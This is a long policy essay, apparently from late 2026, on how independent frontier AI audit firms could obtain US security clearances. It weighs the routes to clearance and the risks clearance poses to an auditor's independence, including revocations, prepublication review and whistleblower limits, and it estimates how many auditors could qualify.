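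Clearances are slow. Contractor staff wait an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance, and one of Reuters' sources said some estimates put Chinese AI models only 90 days behind American ones. Unless the NSA found a faster process or used people who already had clearances, its requirement could delay American researchers by more than twice that gap. Some foreign cryptographers could also lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

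The legal basis the NSA would use is unclear. Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify information about cryptology, but only if the government owns or controls it. Information from a company working under an agreement with the NSA could meet that condition more easily than information from a company acting alone. Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would be formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. If they covered auditors, a firm without cleared staff could no longer test whether a model can break encryption, one of the more dangerous capabilities a model might have.

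### A nonprofit with 40 staff

Suppose a nonprofit audit firm in Oakland, California, has 40 employees: 28 US citizens, seven green card holders and five people on work visas. The firm gets 30 percent of its income from a British charitable foundation. Its executive director is American. Its research director, who designs the tests and sits on the firm's five-member board, is a Canadian with a green card. Nobody on the staff or the board has a clearance, and the office has no secure room.

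The nonprofit wants to audit a frontier AI developer that also supplies a model to a classified military network. It can start examining the weights, the training records and most of the security practices as soon as the developer agrees, though export controls could still restrict this work. Forlini reports that in June the government subjected two Anthropic models to export controls before allowing them back on the market. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it. Green card holders are exempt, so the seven at the nonprofit could keep working with such a model, but the five people on visas might need a license.

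The nonprofit needs access to classified information for the nuclear tests, the NSA's benchmark and the military network. It could get that access in five ways.

### A contract with a government agency

The most conventional way for an audit firm to be cleared is to work for an agency that needs help with something classified. CAISI is an obvious candidate. According to the Congressional Research Service, its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release.

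CAISI could sponsor the nonprofit without buying anything from it, because section 117.2(a)(4) of the NISP rule expressly includes cooperative research and development agreements. In these agreements, a federal laboratory contributes staff, equipment or facilities to a joint project but no money. The nonprofit could therefore remain financially independent of the government.

To sponsor the nonprofit, though, CAISI would have to need it for classified work. Under the Federal Register text, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency are in charge of the benchmark, and CAISI's parent institute has only a consulting role. CAISI would probably need the NSA's consent to bring in an outside firm to run the tests, or the NSA could sponsor the firm directly.

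The next obstacle would be the nonprofit's foreign ties. DCSA could ask it to replace some of the British money or show that it could survive without that money. The research director, who is Canadian, would be a bigger problem. The board could normally exclude a foreign director from classified information, but it would have to affirm that the research director could be kept away from the classified work, which the research director currently designs. The nonprofit would have to put a US citizen in charge of the government project and keep its research director out of it.

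If all that worked, perhaps six citizens could be ready for Top Secret work in about a year and a half. They could run the benchmark for CAISI at a government site, so the nonprofit would not need its own secure room. For the nuclear tests, the Department of Energy would also have to agree to show them Restricted Data.

This route covers only the government's project. The six could not use the benchmark in the nonprofit's private audit unless the agency made that audit part of the project, and they could not tell their 34 colleagues what they had learned. The agreement would also not give them the right to enter the developer's offices. This is still the best of the existing routes, because it can clear the organization as well as its staff and an agency can start it without a new law.

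### Sponsorship by the developer

A cleared company can sponsor its subcontractors, so the developer might sponsor its own auditor. That arrangement would create an obvious conflict of interest, but the rule does not prohibit it.

This route doesn't work for the main audit. The developer's commercial models serve no government contract, so the developer can't state on the application that the nonprofit needs classified information. It doesn't matter how much the developer wants the audit or how sensitive its secrets are.

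For testing on the military network, the developer could hire the nonprofit as a subcontractor and sponsor its clearance. The developer would need a facility clearance and a classified contract to run its model there, and the contract would have to call for independent testing. The nonprofit's clearance could not be higher than the developer's. DCSA would examine the British funding and the research director as it would under a contract with CAISI, so the nonprofit would go through nearly as much trouble for access to one deployment of one model. The subcontract would not entitle it to see the NSA's benchmark, and it would no longer need a clearance once the subcontract ended.

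### Access granted directly by an agency

An agency can also bypass the industrial program. Under section 117.2(b)(1), the NISP rule does not limit an agency's authority to give "any individual designated by them" access to classified information under its control. The nonprofit would then need neither a facility clearance nor DCSA's agreement on a remedy for its British funding.

The NSA could, for example, take on three of the nonprofit's American staff as unpaid consultants and let them study the benchmark at NSA offices. They would still have to meet the usual conditions for access, including need-to-know. The wait might be short if the three were recruits who already had clearances from earlier jobs.

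This route depends on why the auditors need to know. Executive Order 12968, which governs access to classified information across the executive branch, covers government employees, contractors, consultants and others who act for or on behalf of an agency. That would include three auditors who advised the NSA on its benchmark, but not three who wanted to see it for a report commissioned by an AI company, unless the agency adopted their purpose as its own. Executive Order 13526 makes a few exceptions to the need-to-know requirement, including one for historians, but none for auditors of private companies.

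Access would belong to the three people, not to the nonprofit. They could not bring documents back to Oakland or put classified findings in the audit report, and the NSA could end the arrangement at any time. The five visa holders and seven green card holders could not ordinarily take part. Agencies rarely make exceptions for non-citizens and would be unlikely to start with a hacking benchmark.

This may still be the most practical option for a single, urgent question. Three auditors who had seen the benchmark could at least tell the NSA if the nonprofit's own tests missed something important. With the agency's permission, they might also give the developer an unclassified version of that warning.

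### The Homeland Security route

The Department of Homeland Security shares classified threat information with companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids and telephone networks. Section 117.22 of the NISP rule covers this program, which the Code of Federal Regulations defines broadly as sharing with authorized people and organizations chosen by the secretary of homeland security.

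The U.S. Code's *Clearances*, which governs these clearances, also requires the secretary to open the application process to owners and operators of critical infrastructure, the industry bodies that represent them, and "any other person that the Secretary determines appropriate". An audit firm does not own critical infrastructure, and an AI developer may or may not count as such infrastructure, but the last phrase could cover both. The secretary could use it without new legislation, and the nonprofit would not need a classified contract.

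The law only lets people apply, however, and doesn't entitle them to a clearance or to any particular classified information. Homeland Security usually grants these clearances at the Secret level, for learning about threats, so they would be especially useful when the nonprofit audits the developer's security. Two of its American security specialists might learn how foreign hackers had been breaking into AI companies and then check whether the developer could withstand the same methods, which would be a better test than one based on guesses.

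The NSA would still control its benchmark, the Department of Energy would control Restricted Data, and the military would decide who could examine a model on its network. The two specialists would also have to describe the developer's weaknesses without revealing the intelligence behind their findings, so the developer could be told to fix something without being told why.

### A new statute

Each existing route fails because a private AI audit is not a government function. Congress could change that with a law that requires the largest developers to be audited, makes certain audits a government purpose, and names an agency to sponsor the firms that carry them out. An auditor would then have a need-to-know for the benchmark and for other classified material relevant to the audit.

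There is some precedent for giving companies access to restricted information without a government contract. When Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in the 1950s, businesses needed Restricted Data for their own commercial work. The resulting access permits, which the NISP rule still refers to, let a company see restricted information about civil uses of nuclear energy. They don't cover weapons data, so the nonprofit could not use one for its bomb tests, but Congress could create something similar for AI audits.

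The NISP rule also allows criminal defendants and their lawyers to see classified information under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980. Defense lawyers work against the government, but the act gives courts a procedure for handling classified information that is necessary for a fair trial. AI auditors have no judge to rule on their requests, so a statute would have to specify who settles disputes between an auditor and the NSA.

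Congress would have less freedom if it tried to force the president to share secrets. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the president's authority over access to national security information comes primarily from the Constitution and doesn't depend on a grant from Congress. Congress could safely set up an application process and establish a reason for access, but a law requiring the NSA to show its benchmark to a particular nonprofit would probably be challenged in court.

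None of this applies to the developer's own secrets. Without classifying anything, Congress could give auditors a right to see weights and training records, set standards for vetting the auditors, and make leaks a crime. For most of the audit, this would be more useful than a clearance because the developer could no longer refuse access.

Recent proposals include some of what a system of cleared AI auditors would need. According to De Mooy, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 includes independent audits and security testing of frontier systems, but the Congressional Research Service described it in July as a discussion draft. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing independent examiners inside the companies, modeled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants. Government agencies, including defense and intelligence agencies,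 would define hazard levels and the safeguards each requires.

How much a statute would help the nonprofit in Oakland would depend on its details. One that borrowed the NISP's rules unchanged would give the nonprofit's US citizens a reason to apply for clearances, but the British foundation and the Canadian research director would still pose the same problems. A more carefully written statute might require clearances only for the nuclear tests, the benchmark and the military network, and let all 40 employees work on the rest after a lighter check. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed neither kind of statute, so this route was not available.

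## What clearance would do to an auditor's independence

However an auditor gets a clearance, someone else can end it. That power belongs to the developer under audit if it sponsors the auditor, and to the government on the other routes.

An auditor needs independence from the developer because it may have to report that the developer's product is unsafe or its claims are false. Independence from the government is a separate matter. The US government buys AI models, promotes the American AI industry and sometimes fights with individual developers. In September 2026 a divided appeals court ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. If an auditor with a Pentagon sponsor praised Anthropic's safety practices, it would seem to contradict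 its sponsor, and if it criticized them, readers could reasonably wonder whether the sponsor had influenced its findings.

### Safeguards against two kinds of influence

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from both commercial and political influence. They propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard terms of engagement keep developers from shopping for a favorable auditor, and that people moving between industry and auditing, in either direction, wait out a cooling-off period. These measures mainly address pressure from companies. The last column of this table extends them to the government.

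| Safeguard | Against the developer's influence | Against the government's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed finances | Fees, grants, shares and free computing from the developer | Agency contracts and grants, and the name of the clearance sponsor |
| Standard terms | The developer cannot shop for a lenient auditor | An agency cannot give friendly auditors better access than critical ones |
| Cooling-off periods | No quick moves between a developer and its auditor | No quick moves between the auditor and the agency whose tests it uses |
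| Freedom from political influence | The developer cannot use its political allies to change a finding | Officials cannot reward or punish a finding |

Clearance makes some of these safeguards harder to apply. The quickest way to staff a cleared team is to hire from defense contractors and intelligence agencies, but a cooling-off period would keep many of those people out. If the period were long, their clearance eligibility might lapse before they could join an audit team.

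Financial disclosure would also miss an auditor's dependence on a government sponsor, because the sponsor mainly provides access. Under a cooperative research agreement, the nonprofit in Oakland would receive no federal money, so it would look independent of the government in its accounts. But it would still lose access to the NSA's benchmark when the agreement ended, so readers of its reports would need to know who its sponsor was. The nonprofit should probably check the wording of that disclosure with DCSA first, since cleared companies may not use a clearance in their advertising.

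Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to define their own measures and criteria instead of validating an approach the company has chosen. A cleared auditor could compare the NSA's benchmark results with its own, but it would not control what the NSA measured.

### Dependence on the sponsor

Suppose the nonprofit got its clearance through a subcontract to test the developer's model on a military network, and after a year it reports that the model behaves badly there. The developer can let the subcontract run out without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, and DCSA can then terminate the clearance because the nonprofit no longer needs classified information. The staff might keep their eligibility for a while, but they couldn't use it there until the nonprofit found another sponsor.

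An auditor that loses a client could also lose its ability to do classified work for others, if that client was its only sponsor. A firm with classified contracts from three separate sponsors would keep its clearance if one of them dropped it, but a new firm would probably have only one sponsor.

The developer would also have some influence over what the nonprofit published. A standard clause in Defense Department contracts bars contractors from releasing even unclassified information about the work without the contracting officer's approval, and subcontractors have to send their requests through the prime contractor. The nonprofit would therefore have to send its criticism through the developer, which would see the draft before the government decided whether to approve its release.

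Government sponsorship removes this problem and creates another, because an agency that has bought the model, or told Congress that it is safe, has its own reasons to dislike a bad result. The inspectors general who hire accountants for intelligence agencies are better placed to sponsor an auditor, because they don't run the programs under audit. Frontier AI audits have no equivalent office. The NSA has the expertise, but it helped create the benchmark.

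### Why courts rarely review a revocation

The government can also take away an individual auditor's clearance, and courts have mostly refused to examine its reasons. The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explains in *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025). Thomas Egan lost his job at a naval facility after the Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record. The Navy gave him a chance to respond, then upheld the denial. An appeals court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' appeals, could review whether the Navy had decided correctly.

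The Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that nobody has a "right" to a clearance, and that a clearance decision is a prediction about whether someone might compromise secrets, which people without the relevant expertise cannot sensibly second-guess. The board could check that the Navy had denied the clearance, that Egan's job required one and that he had received the procedures he was due, but it could not review whether the denial was justified.

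*Egan* was about a statute and an administrative board, so it did not settle whether judges could hear constitutional claims. In *Lee v. Garland* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit largely settled that question, at least for the federal courts in Washington. The FBI had revoked Jason Lee's clearance and fired him, and he sued under the First and Fifth Amendments and civil rights law. The judges held unanimously that courts could not hear his claims, according to *D.C. Circuit Review*, a summary on the Yale Journal on Regulation's Notice & Comment blog. They limited their reasoning to cases where Congress has not restricted the executive's discretion. A law on AI audits could therefore set standards for auditors' clearances and authorize courts to enforce them, although the government would probably challenge it.

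Judges can still review how the government reached its decision. In 1993 the same appeals court agreed to consider whether questions in the clearance process violated employees' privacy and their right against self-incrimination. In 2012 it ruled that an FBI employee could pursue a discrimination claim if colleagues had prompted a security review by knowingly giving false information. Neither case required a judge to decide whether someone could be trusted with secrets.

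Courts differ in how they describe the limit. In April 2026 the appeals court in Chicago called *Egan* a "nonjurisdictional limit", meaning it restricts what judges may review without removing their power to hear the case. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reports that the employee who sued still lost.

### Clearances as political punishment

In April 2025 President Trump suspended clearances at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company, because it employed Christopher Krebs. Krebs had run the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency during Trump's first term and had rejected claims that the 2020 election was rigged. In *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*, the White House told agencies to revoke any clearance Krebs held and to suspend clearances at "entities associated with Krebs, including SentinelOne", while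 they reviewed whether those clearances were in the national interest. Trump did not accuse any of the company's other employees of wrongdoing.

SentinelOne replied that fewer than 10 of its employees had clearances and that it would cooperate with a review, according to Zero Day's *Trump Signs Memorandum Revoking Security Clearance of Former CISA Director Chris Krebs*. Krebs resigned from the company about a week later. No court appears to have ruled on the memorandum. Trump took a similar step against Miles Taylor, a former Homeland Security official who had criticized him. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) says the order also suspended clearances at entities associated with Taylor, including the University of Pennsylvania.

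A large software company can manage without 10 clearances, but an audit firm might not survive a similar order. If the nonprofit in Oakland had six cleared people, a blanket suspension would stop all its classified work. It would also put the nonprofit's own clearance at risk, because a cleared company's security officer and insider threat official must hold clearances at all times. Critics have already attacked several AI evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, so an employee's past associations could plausibly lead to such an order.

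The cases about law firms have produced more rulings. In its decision on WilmerHale, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) traces the campaign against law firms to February 2025, when Trump suspended the clearances of staff at Covington & Burling who had helped Jack Smith, the special counsel who had prosecuted him. Trump then issued orders against Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey that also restricted the firms' access to federal buildings and threatened their clients' government contracts. In *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Howell (2025) wrote that no president had ever issued an order like the one against Perkins Coie. In *Jenner & Block LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), the judge described the targets as firms that had not bowed to the administration's "political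 orthodoxy".

All four firms sued and won in the trial court, but the clearance suspensions were the hardest part to challenge. *Executive Overreach and the Rule of Law in Trump II*, from a Stanford Law Review symposium, recounts that an early ruling in WilmerHale's case blocked other sections but left the suspensions in force, citing *Lee*. In the final ruling, the judge decided he could review the suspensions after all, because the firm was challenging the lack of any process and not a judgment about a particular employee.

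Nine other large firms, only one of which Trump had named in an order, chose not to fight and promised a total of $940 million in free legal work. An audit firm under similar pressure could make a less visible concession, such as softening a report.

### The lawyer Mark Zaid

Mark Zaid's position is closer to an auditor's, because he needs classified information to work for private clients who are often in dispute with the government. He had held a clearance for more than two decades. In March 2025 Trump listed him among the people who would lose access to classified information, along with Hillary Clinton, Kamala Harris and Joe Biden, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). Agencies revoked his clearance without assessing him individually, and the director of national intelligence at the time agreed in an interview that the revocations had been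 "fun".

On December 23, 2025, Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia granted Zaid a preliminary injunction. Ali found that Zaid had lost his clearance solely because he had represented whistleblowers and other clients opposed to the government. He concluded that the revocation had probably violated the First Amendment, Zaid's right to due process and his clients' right to a lawyer of their choice. Ali also wrote that, as a result of the revocation, Zaid had to turn clients away and the government denied him access to a complaint he had helped a whistleblower file.

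The government said in January that it would obey the injunction while it appealed, but did not rule out agencies revoking the clearance again for new reasons, according to Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al*. The Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored* (2026) reports that the government, in its February brief, described access to secrets as a matter for the executive branch alone.

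The government was less consistent in the law firm cases. On March 2, 2026, the Justice Department told the appeals court that it would drop them. It then reversed itself, and the court let it continue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for Appellants* (2026) followed on March 6.

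The D.C. Circuit heard all five cases on May 14. A government lawyer argued that courts could not review the president's decision to revoke a clearance, even if the reason was race, religion or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al*. Judge Neomi Rao seemed more open to the government's case than her colleagues did. The ABA Journal's *Appeals court shows some skepticism of Trump's effort to punish law firms* reports that she was uneasy about district courts monitoring revocations "in perpetuity". In *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*, Bloomberg Government expected a decision within weeks, but none appears to have come by early December.

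Even if Zaid and the law firms win, their victory may not protect an auditor whose clearance is revoked through an individual review. Suppose an auditor publishes a report that embarrasses the administration. If the president cancels her clearance the next day, the trial court rulings suggest that she can sue. But if officials open an individual review, find a foreign trip she forgot to report, and revoke her clearance six months later, *Lee* would probably prevent a court from considering whether the trip was the real reason. She would still have the ordinary hearing and appeal, but those would focus on the trip.

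### Prepublication review

Clearance also restricts what people can publish. Standard Form 312 requires cleared people to check with an authorized official if they are unsure whether something is classified. People with access to SCI sign a further agreement that requires prepublication review of anything they write that contains SCI, or that they have reason to believe is derived from it. They must submit the work before showing it to anyone not authorized to see it. The requirement covers fiction and continues after they leave the job. The reviewing agency has 30 working days to respond.

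The Supreme Court upheld this kind of agreement in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. For the purposes of the case, the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. The court still ruled that Snepp had broken his agreement and that the government could take all his profits.

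In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), five former government employees challenged the review systems of four agencies. They argued that the rules were vague, reviews took too long, and officials could censor material that was not secret. A federal appeals court in Virginia relied on *Snepp* and found the systems reasonable. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

The delay would probably matter more than lost profits to a nonprofit that gives its reports away. Thirty working days is six weeks, which is as long as Transluce's staff will spend at OpenAI. An auditor who finds a dangerous flaw a week before a model's release could not count on getting permission to warn anyone outside the government before the release.

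Publishing classified information can also be a crime. The Espionage Act provides up to 10 years in prison for each count of willfully giving national defense information to someone not entitled to receive it. Courts have not accepted public interest as a defense. A separate law with the same maximum sentence covers codes and communications intelligence, so it could apply to an audit of a model's ability to break encryption. Under the Atomic Energy Act, disclosing Restricted Data with intent to harm the United States can lead to life imprisonment.

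A clearance can make it harder for auditors to publish even findings that don't draw on classified information. Suppose an uncleared auditor discovers through ordinary testing that a model can take over a common type of factory controller. The auditor can publish this if the developer agrees. A cleared auditor who makes the same discovery after seeing the NSA's benchmark may have to convince officials that it did not come from the benchmark. An audit firm could avoid this by keeping its public testing team away from classified work, but then the people who knew most about the model's abilities could not help design the public tests.

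### Whistleblower channels and their gaps

Contractor staff who find wrongdoing in classified work can report it to certain officials. The main law for contractors of civilian agencies, section 4712 of Title 41, forbids employers from punishing them for reporting gross mismanagement of a federal contract, related lawbreaking, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can report to an inspector general, GAO, a member of Congress or the officials who oversee the contract, among others. A similar law covers defense contractors. Neither law permits giving classified information to anyone not authorized to have it.

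Both laws also exclude contractors' reports about work for intelligence agencies, so an auditor's protection would depend on which agency was her firm's customer. Section 4712 would probably protect her if the customer was CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, but it would not protect her if the customer was the NSA.

Congress gave intelligence contractors' staff separate protection in January 2018. Their employers may not punish them for lawful reports to an inspector general, the director of national intelligence or the congressional intelligence committees, and agencies may not revoke their clearances in retaliation. But the executive branch enforces these rules itself, and employees have no right to sue over the merits of a clearance decision.

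The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives an employee or contractor of an intelligence agency a way to take classified information to Congress. The person reports an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the person can approach the committees directly, after giving notice and getting instructions on how to do it securely.

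An urgent concern normally must involve a serious problem in an intelligence activity. In 2019 a whistleblower whom Zaid represented complained about Trump's dealings with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general considered the complaint credible and urgent. Justice Department lawyers concluded that it did not concern an intelligence activity, and the acting director of national intelligence did not send it to Congress by the deadline. The committees received it only after the dispute became public.

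### When a classified test contradicts a public claim

Suppose a developer announces that its new model cannot break into a well-defended network without expert help. The nonprofit's uncleared team tests the model, fails to make it break in and publishes a report calling the claim well supported. Meanwhile, six cleared colleagues are running the NSA's classified benchmark under a government agreement, and the model breaks in without help in seven of 10 attempts. One of the six has read the public report and realizes its conclusion is probably wrong.

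| Whom she might tell | Is she allowed to? |
|---|---|
| The other five cleared staff | Yes, if their part of the project requires it |
| The executive director | Yes, if the director has the right clearance and a need-to-know |
| The research director and other uncleared staff | No |
| Her contacts at the sponsoring agency and the NSA | Yes |
| The developer's cleared staff | Only with the agency's permission |
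| The developer's board | Only cleared directors, and only with the agency's permission |
| An inspector general | Yes, through a secure channel |
| The congressional intelligence committees | Possibly, starting with the inspector general |
| Her own lawyer | Only if the government has authorized the lawyer to receive the information |
| Consumer or securities regulators | Not on her own authority; the agency could tell officials with the right clearances |
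| Journalists, customers and the public | No |

Her obvious first step is to tell the sponsoring agency. Executive Order 14409 lets officials share their assessments with developers, so the NSA could inform the company's cleared staff, who could press for a correction. But the order does not require officials to do this. They might worry that a correction would reveal what the benchmark can detect, or want the model released on time.

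The board committee meant to receive auditors' findings under the White House accord would not help her much, because directors without clearances could not hear this finding.

An inspector general could hear her complaint but oversees the agency, not the developer. A company's false public statement is not, by itself, waste or abuse in a government program. Her complaint would be stronger if officials had knowingly ignored the result, or if the developer had repeated the claim to win a federal contract. She could argue that the benchmark is an intelligence activity because the NSA is involved, but the false claim came from a private company. Officials could reject her complaint on the same ground Justice Department lawyers used in 2019.

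She could also challenge the classification itself. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, and it encourages people with authorized access to challenge decisions they think are wrong. The agency should respond within 60 days. If it hasn't answered after 120 days, she can take the challenge to an interagency panel. She would probably lose, because officials have good reasons to keep the results of a hacking test secret. The order also excludes documents that must go through prepublication review, so she could not use this procedure to get a draft report released.

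Meanwhile, the nonprofit's published report still supports the developer's claim, and she cannot tell the colleagues who wrote it. If the executive director knows, the nonprofit could withdraw its conclusion without giving a reason, but a sudden withdrawal might reveal the classified result. The nonprofit could instead follow the example of the general notice in federal accounts and state in every report that it gives no opinion on abilities that the government tests in secret. Its reports would be less useful, but it would not have to stand by a conclusion that one of its employees knew to be doubtful.

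A nonprofit auditor would do better to negotiate with the agency before starting any classified work. The agreement could require the agency to decide within 30 days what the nonprofit may say publicly when a classified result contradicts a developer's safety claim. It could also let the nonprofit withdraw a conclusion without explaining why. If every audit firm had the same terms, agencies could not offer better ones to auditors who caused them less trouble.

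### The case for clearing auditors

A nonprofit without cleared staff would have published the same mistaken report, and nobody there would have known it was wrong. In the example, clearance gave one employee the evidence and a lawful way to take it to officials. If the test took place during the government's 30 days of early access, those officials could ask the developer to delay the release or add safeguards. A secret warning then could prevent more harm than a public report several months later.

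Clearance would also make auditors less dependent on the developer's account. If a company says the government tested its model and found nothing alarming, an uncleared auditor can only repeat the claim or leave it out. A cleared auditor could ask to see the result. Access to threat intelligence would also reduce this dependence, especially for attack methods the developer had never heard of.

Uncleared auditors cannot freely publish everything they learn either, as Transluce's terms with OpenAI show. Breaking a private agreement usually leads to a lawsuit, not prison, but the agreement may leave the public just as uninformed. Congress can also hear classified findings in closed session. A member of an intelligence committee who learned that a developer's safety claim was false could question officials, press for a correction or propose a new law without publishing the test.

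Staying uncleared would not protect an auditor from political punishment either. The orders against the law firms went well beyond clearances and included penalties that could hurt a firm with no cleared employees. The known political revocations affect a very small share of the roughly four million people with clearances, though an auditor who criticizes powerful companies or agencies is a more likely target than most. Some cleared auditors have also stood up to the agencies they work for, as the NSA's accountants did over its fiscal 2023 accounts.

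These reasons justify having some cleared auditors, but not requiring clearances for every audit, because most audit tasks involve no government secrets. The danger to independence also grows with the share of a firm's work that needs a clearance. If classified testing supplied a tenth of the nonprofit's income, it could probably risk annoying its sponsor. If the government required a clearance for all frontier AI audits, a single suspension could put the firm out of business, and its staff would remember that whenever they wrote something officials might dislike.

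## How many AI auditors would qualify under full and lighter vetting

Any requirement for cleared auditors would apply to a field already short of people. Six AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, and CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts proposal that would give independent auditors advance access to models and the power to question developers. Irwin found too few people with the right skills to staff such a system, and training more may take longer than many realize.

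Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so auditors also have to keep learning. Audits may also need more people. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught some recent incidents, so outside evaluators should work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Apollo does this kind of work and would benefit from this change, but if it is right, each audit will occupy a team for months.

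There appears to be no published estimate of how many of these people could get a clearance. The estimate below is rough, and most of its inputs are assumptions. Each assumption is labeled, so readers who disagree with one can substitute their own number.

### Who does the work now

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do and whether people could lose control of them, lists 25 technical staff and seven operations staff on its website, apart from its leadership and policy staff. Its evaluation jobs are on site in Berkeley, California. Apollo Research said in a 2026 job advertisement that it had about 35 people in London and elsewhere in Europe and was opening an office in San Francisco. Transluce and Goodfire, which are also taking part in OpenAI's pilot, are in San Francisco. Other organizations include AVERI, which works on safety and security auditing, and Irregular, which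 specializes in cybersecurity tests.

The table counts only people who could do the technical work of an audit. The low figure for METR comes from METR's website, and the other figures are estimates or guesses.

| Body | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 25 | 35 | Listed technical staff; the high figure adds leaders and others who do technical work |
| Apollo Research | 20 | 45 | Assumed technical share of about 35 staff; the high figure allows for growth in San Francisco |
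| Transluce, Goodfire, AVERI, Irregular and smaller bodies | 55 | 170 | Assumption |
| Total | 100 | 250 | |

The largest estimate, in the last row before the total, is also the weakest. Some of these organizations do a lot of research that isn't auditing, so the answer depends partly on who counts as an auditor.

### How many are US citizens

Nobody seems to publish data on the citizenship of AI auditors, or of AI researchers in the United States generally. The closest figure comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites the center's finding that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023.

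The share of citizens among leading researchers is probably at least 30 percent and could be much higher. The 30 percent who were born and educated in the United States must nearly all be citizens. Some of the other 70 percent could also be eligible for a clearance, because many people born abroad have become citizens and an American with a doctorate from Oxford counts as foreign-educated.

The share of US citizens may be different among auditors than among researchers in general. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, suggests in its 2025 report *Building AI Surge Capacity* that staff at safety nonprofits may be more likely to be citizens than staff at large technology companies, because small organizations find it harder to sponsor visas. Apollo is an exception, since it offers visa sponsorship and most of its staff are in Europe. The estimate below assumes that 25 percent of auditors are citizens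 in the low case, 40 percent in the middle case and 60 percent in the high case.

### From qualified people to cleared auditors

The calculation multiplies the number of qualified people by the share who get through each later step:

**cleared auditors = qualified people × citizens × willing to apply × granted × still available after the wait**

Each percentage applies to the people left after the previous step.

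| Step | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people | 100 | 150 | 250 | Staff estimate above |
| US citizens | 25% | 40% | 60% | Assumption, informed by the 70 percent figure |
| Willing to apply | 30% | 50% | 70% | Assumption; no survey |
| Granted a Top Secret clearance | 70% | 85% | 95% | Assumption, below the 98 percent of all cases that end favorably |
| Still available after the wait | 60% | 75% | 90% | Assumption, for a wait of about eight months |
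| **Cleared auditors** | **3** | **19** | **90** | |

In the middle case, 60 of the 150 people are citizens, 30 of those apply, about 26 are cleared, and 19 are still willing and able to do the job by then. The extremes are unlikely because every assumption would have to be wrong in the same direction.

The success rate is lower than the official one because defense contractors tend to put forward candidates they expect to pass. Many AI auditors live in the San Francisco area. The experts LawAI consulted said that recreational drug use is more common there and that the rules on it discourage people from applying.

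People might decline to apply for other reasons, such as having to report their foreign travel or submit their writing for review for the rest of their lives. Those who do apply have well-paid alternatives while they wait. METR's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* offers $286,000 to $503,000 a year, and the best-paid researchers at AI companies earn millions.

For comparison, Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI. Fully cleared teams of that size at all six companies in the White House accord at the same time would require 36 people. Under the middle estimate, there would be enough people for three teams.

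That is still somewhat optimistic, because it assumes that every auditor's employer gets a facility clearance. If a firm failed to get one, none of its staff would qualify, however loyal they were.

### Which assumption matters most

Changing one middle value at a time shows what would help.

| Change | Cleared auditors |
|---|---|
| None | 19 |
| Non-citizens become eligible on the same terms | 48 |
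| Every eligible person applies | 38 |
| The pool of qualified people grows to 250 | 32 |
| Nobody leaves during the wait | 26 |
| Every application succeeds | 23 |

The citizenship requirement rules out the most potential auditors, and unlike the other factors, it is a rule the government could change for some kinds of audit. Unwillingness to be vetted rules out the next largest group. Delays and denials matter less here, though they dominate most discussion of clearances, because most potential auditors are out of the pool before that stage.

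The ranking depends on the middle values. If 60 percent of auditors were citizens and only 30 percent would apply, willingness would matter more than citizenship. An anonymous survey of a few hundred people could settle both numbers and would be worth doing before a clearance requirement became law.

People who pass one step may also be more likely to pass the others. Someone who has already worked for a national laboratory is more likely to be a citizen, to want a clearance and to get one. If such people make up a distinct group within the field, multiplying the average shares for each step will understate how many people pass them all.

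### Clearing outside experts quickly

LawAI studied the related problem of how the government could bring in outside AI experts within days or weeks during an emergency, such as the theft of a model's weights. Its researchers reviewed the hiring rules, interviewed people in government, industry, universities and nonprofits, and concluded that existing methods are much too slow. Even the faster hiring methods usually take three to six months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to intelligence material takes at least six months and often a year or more.

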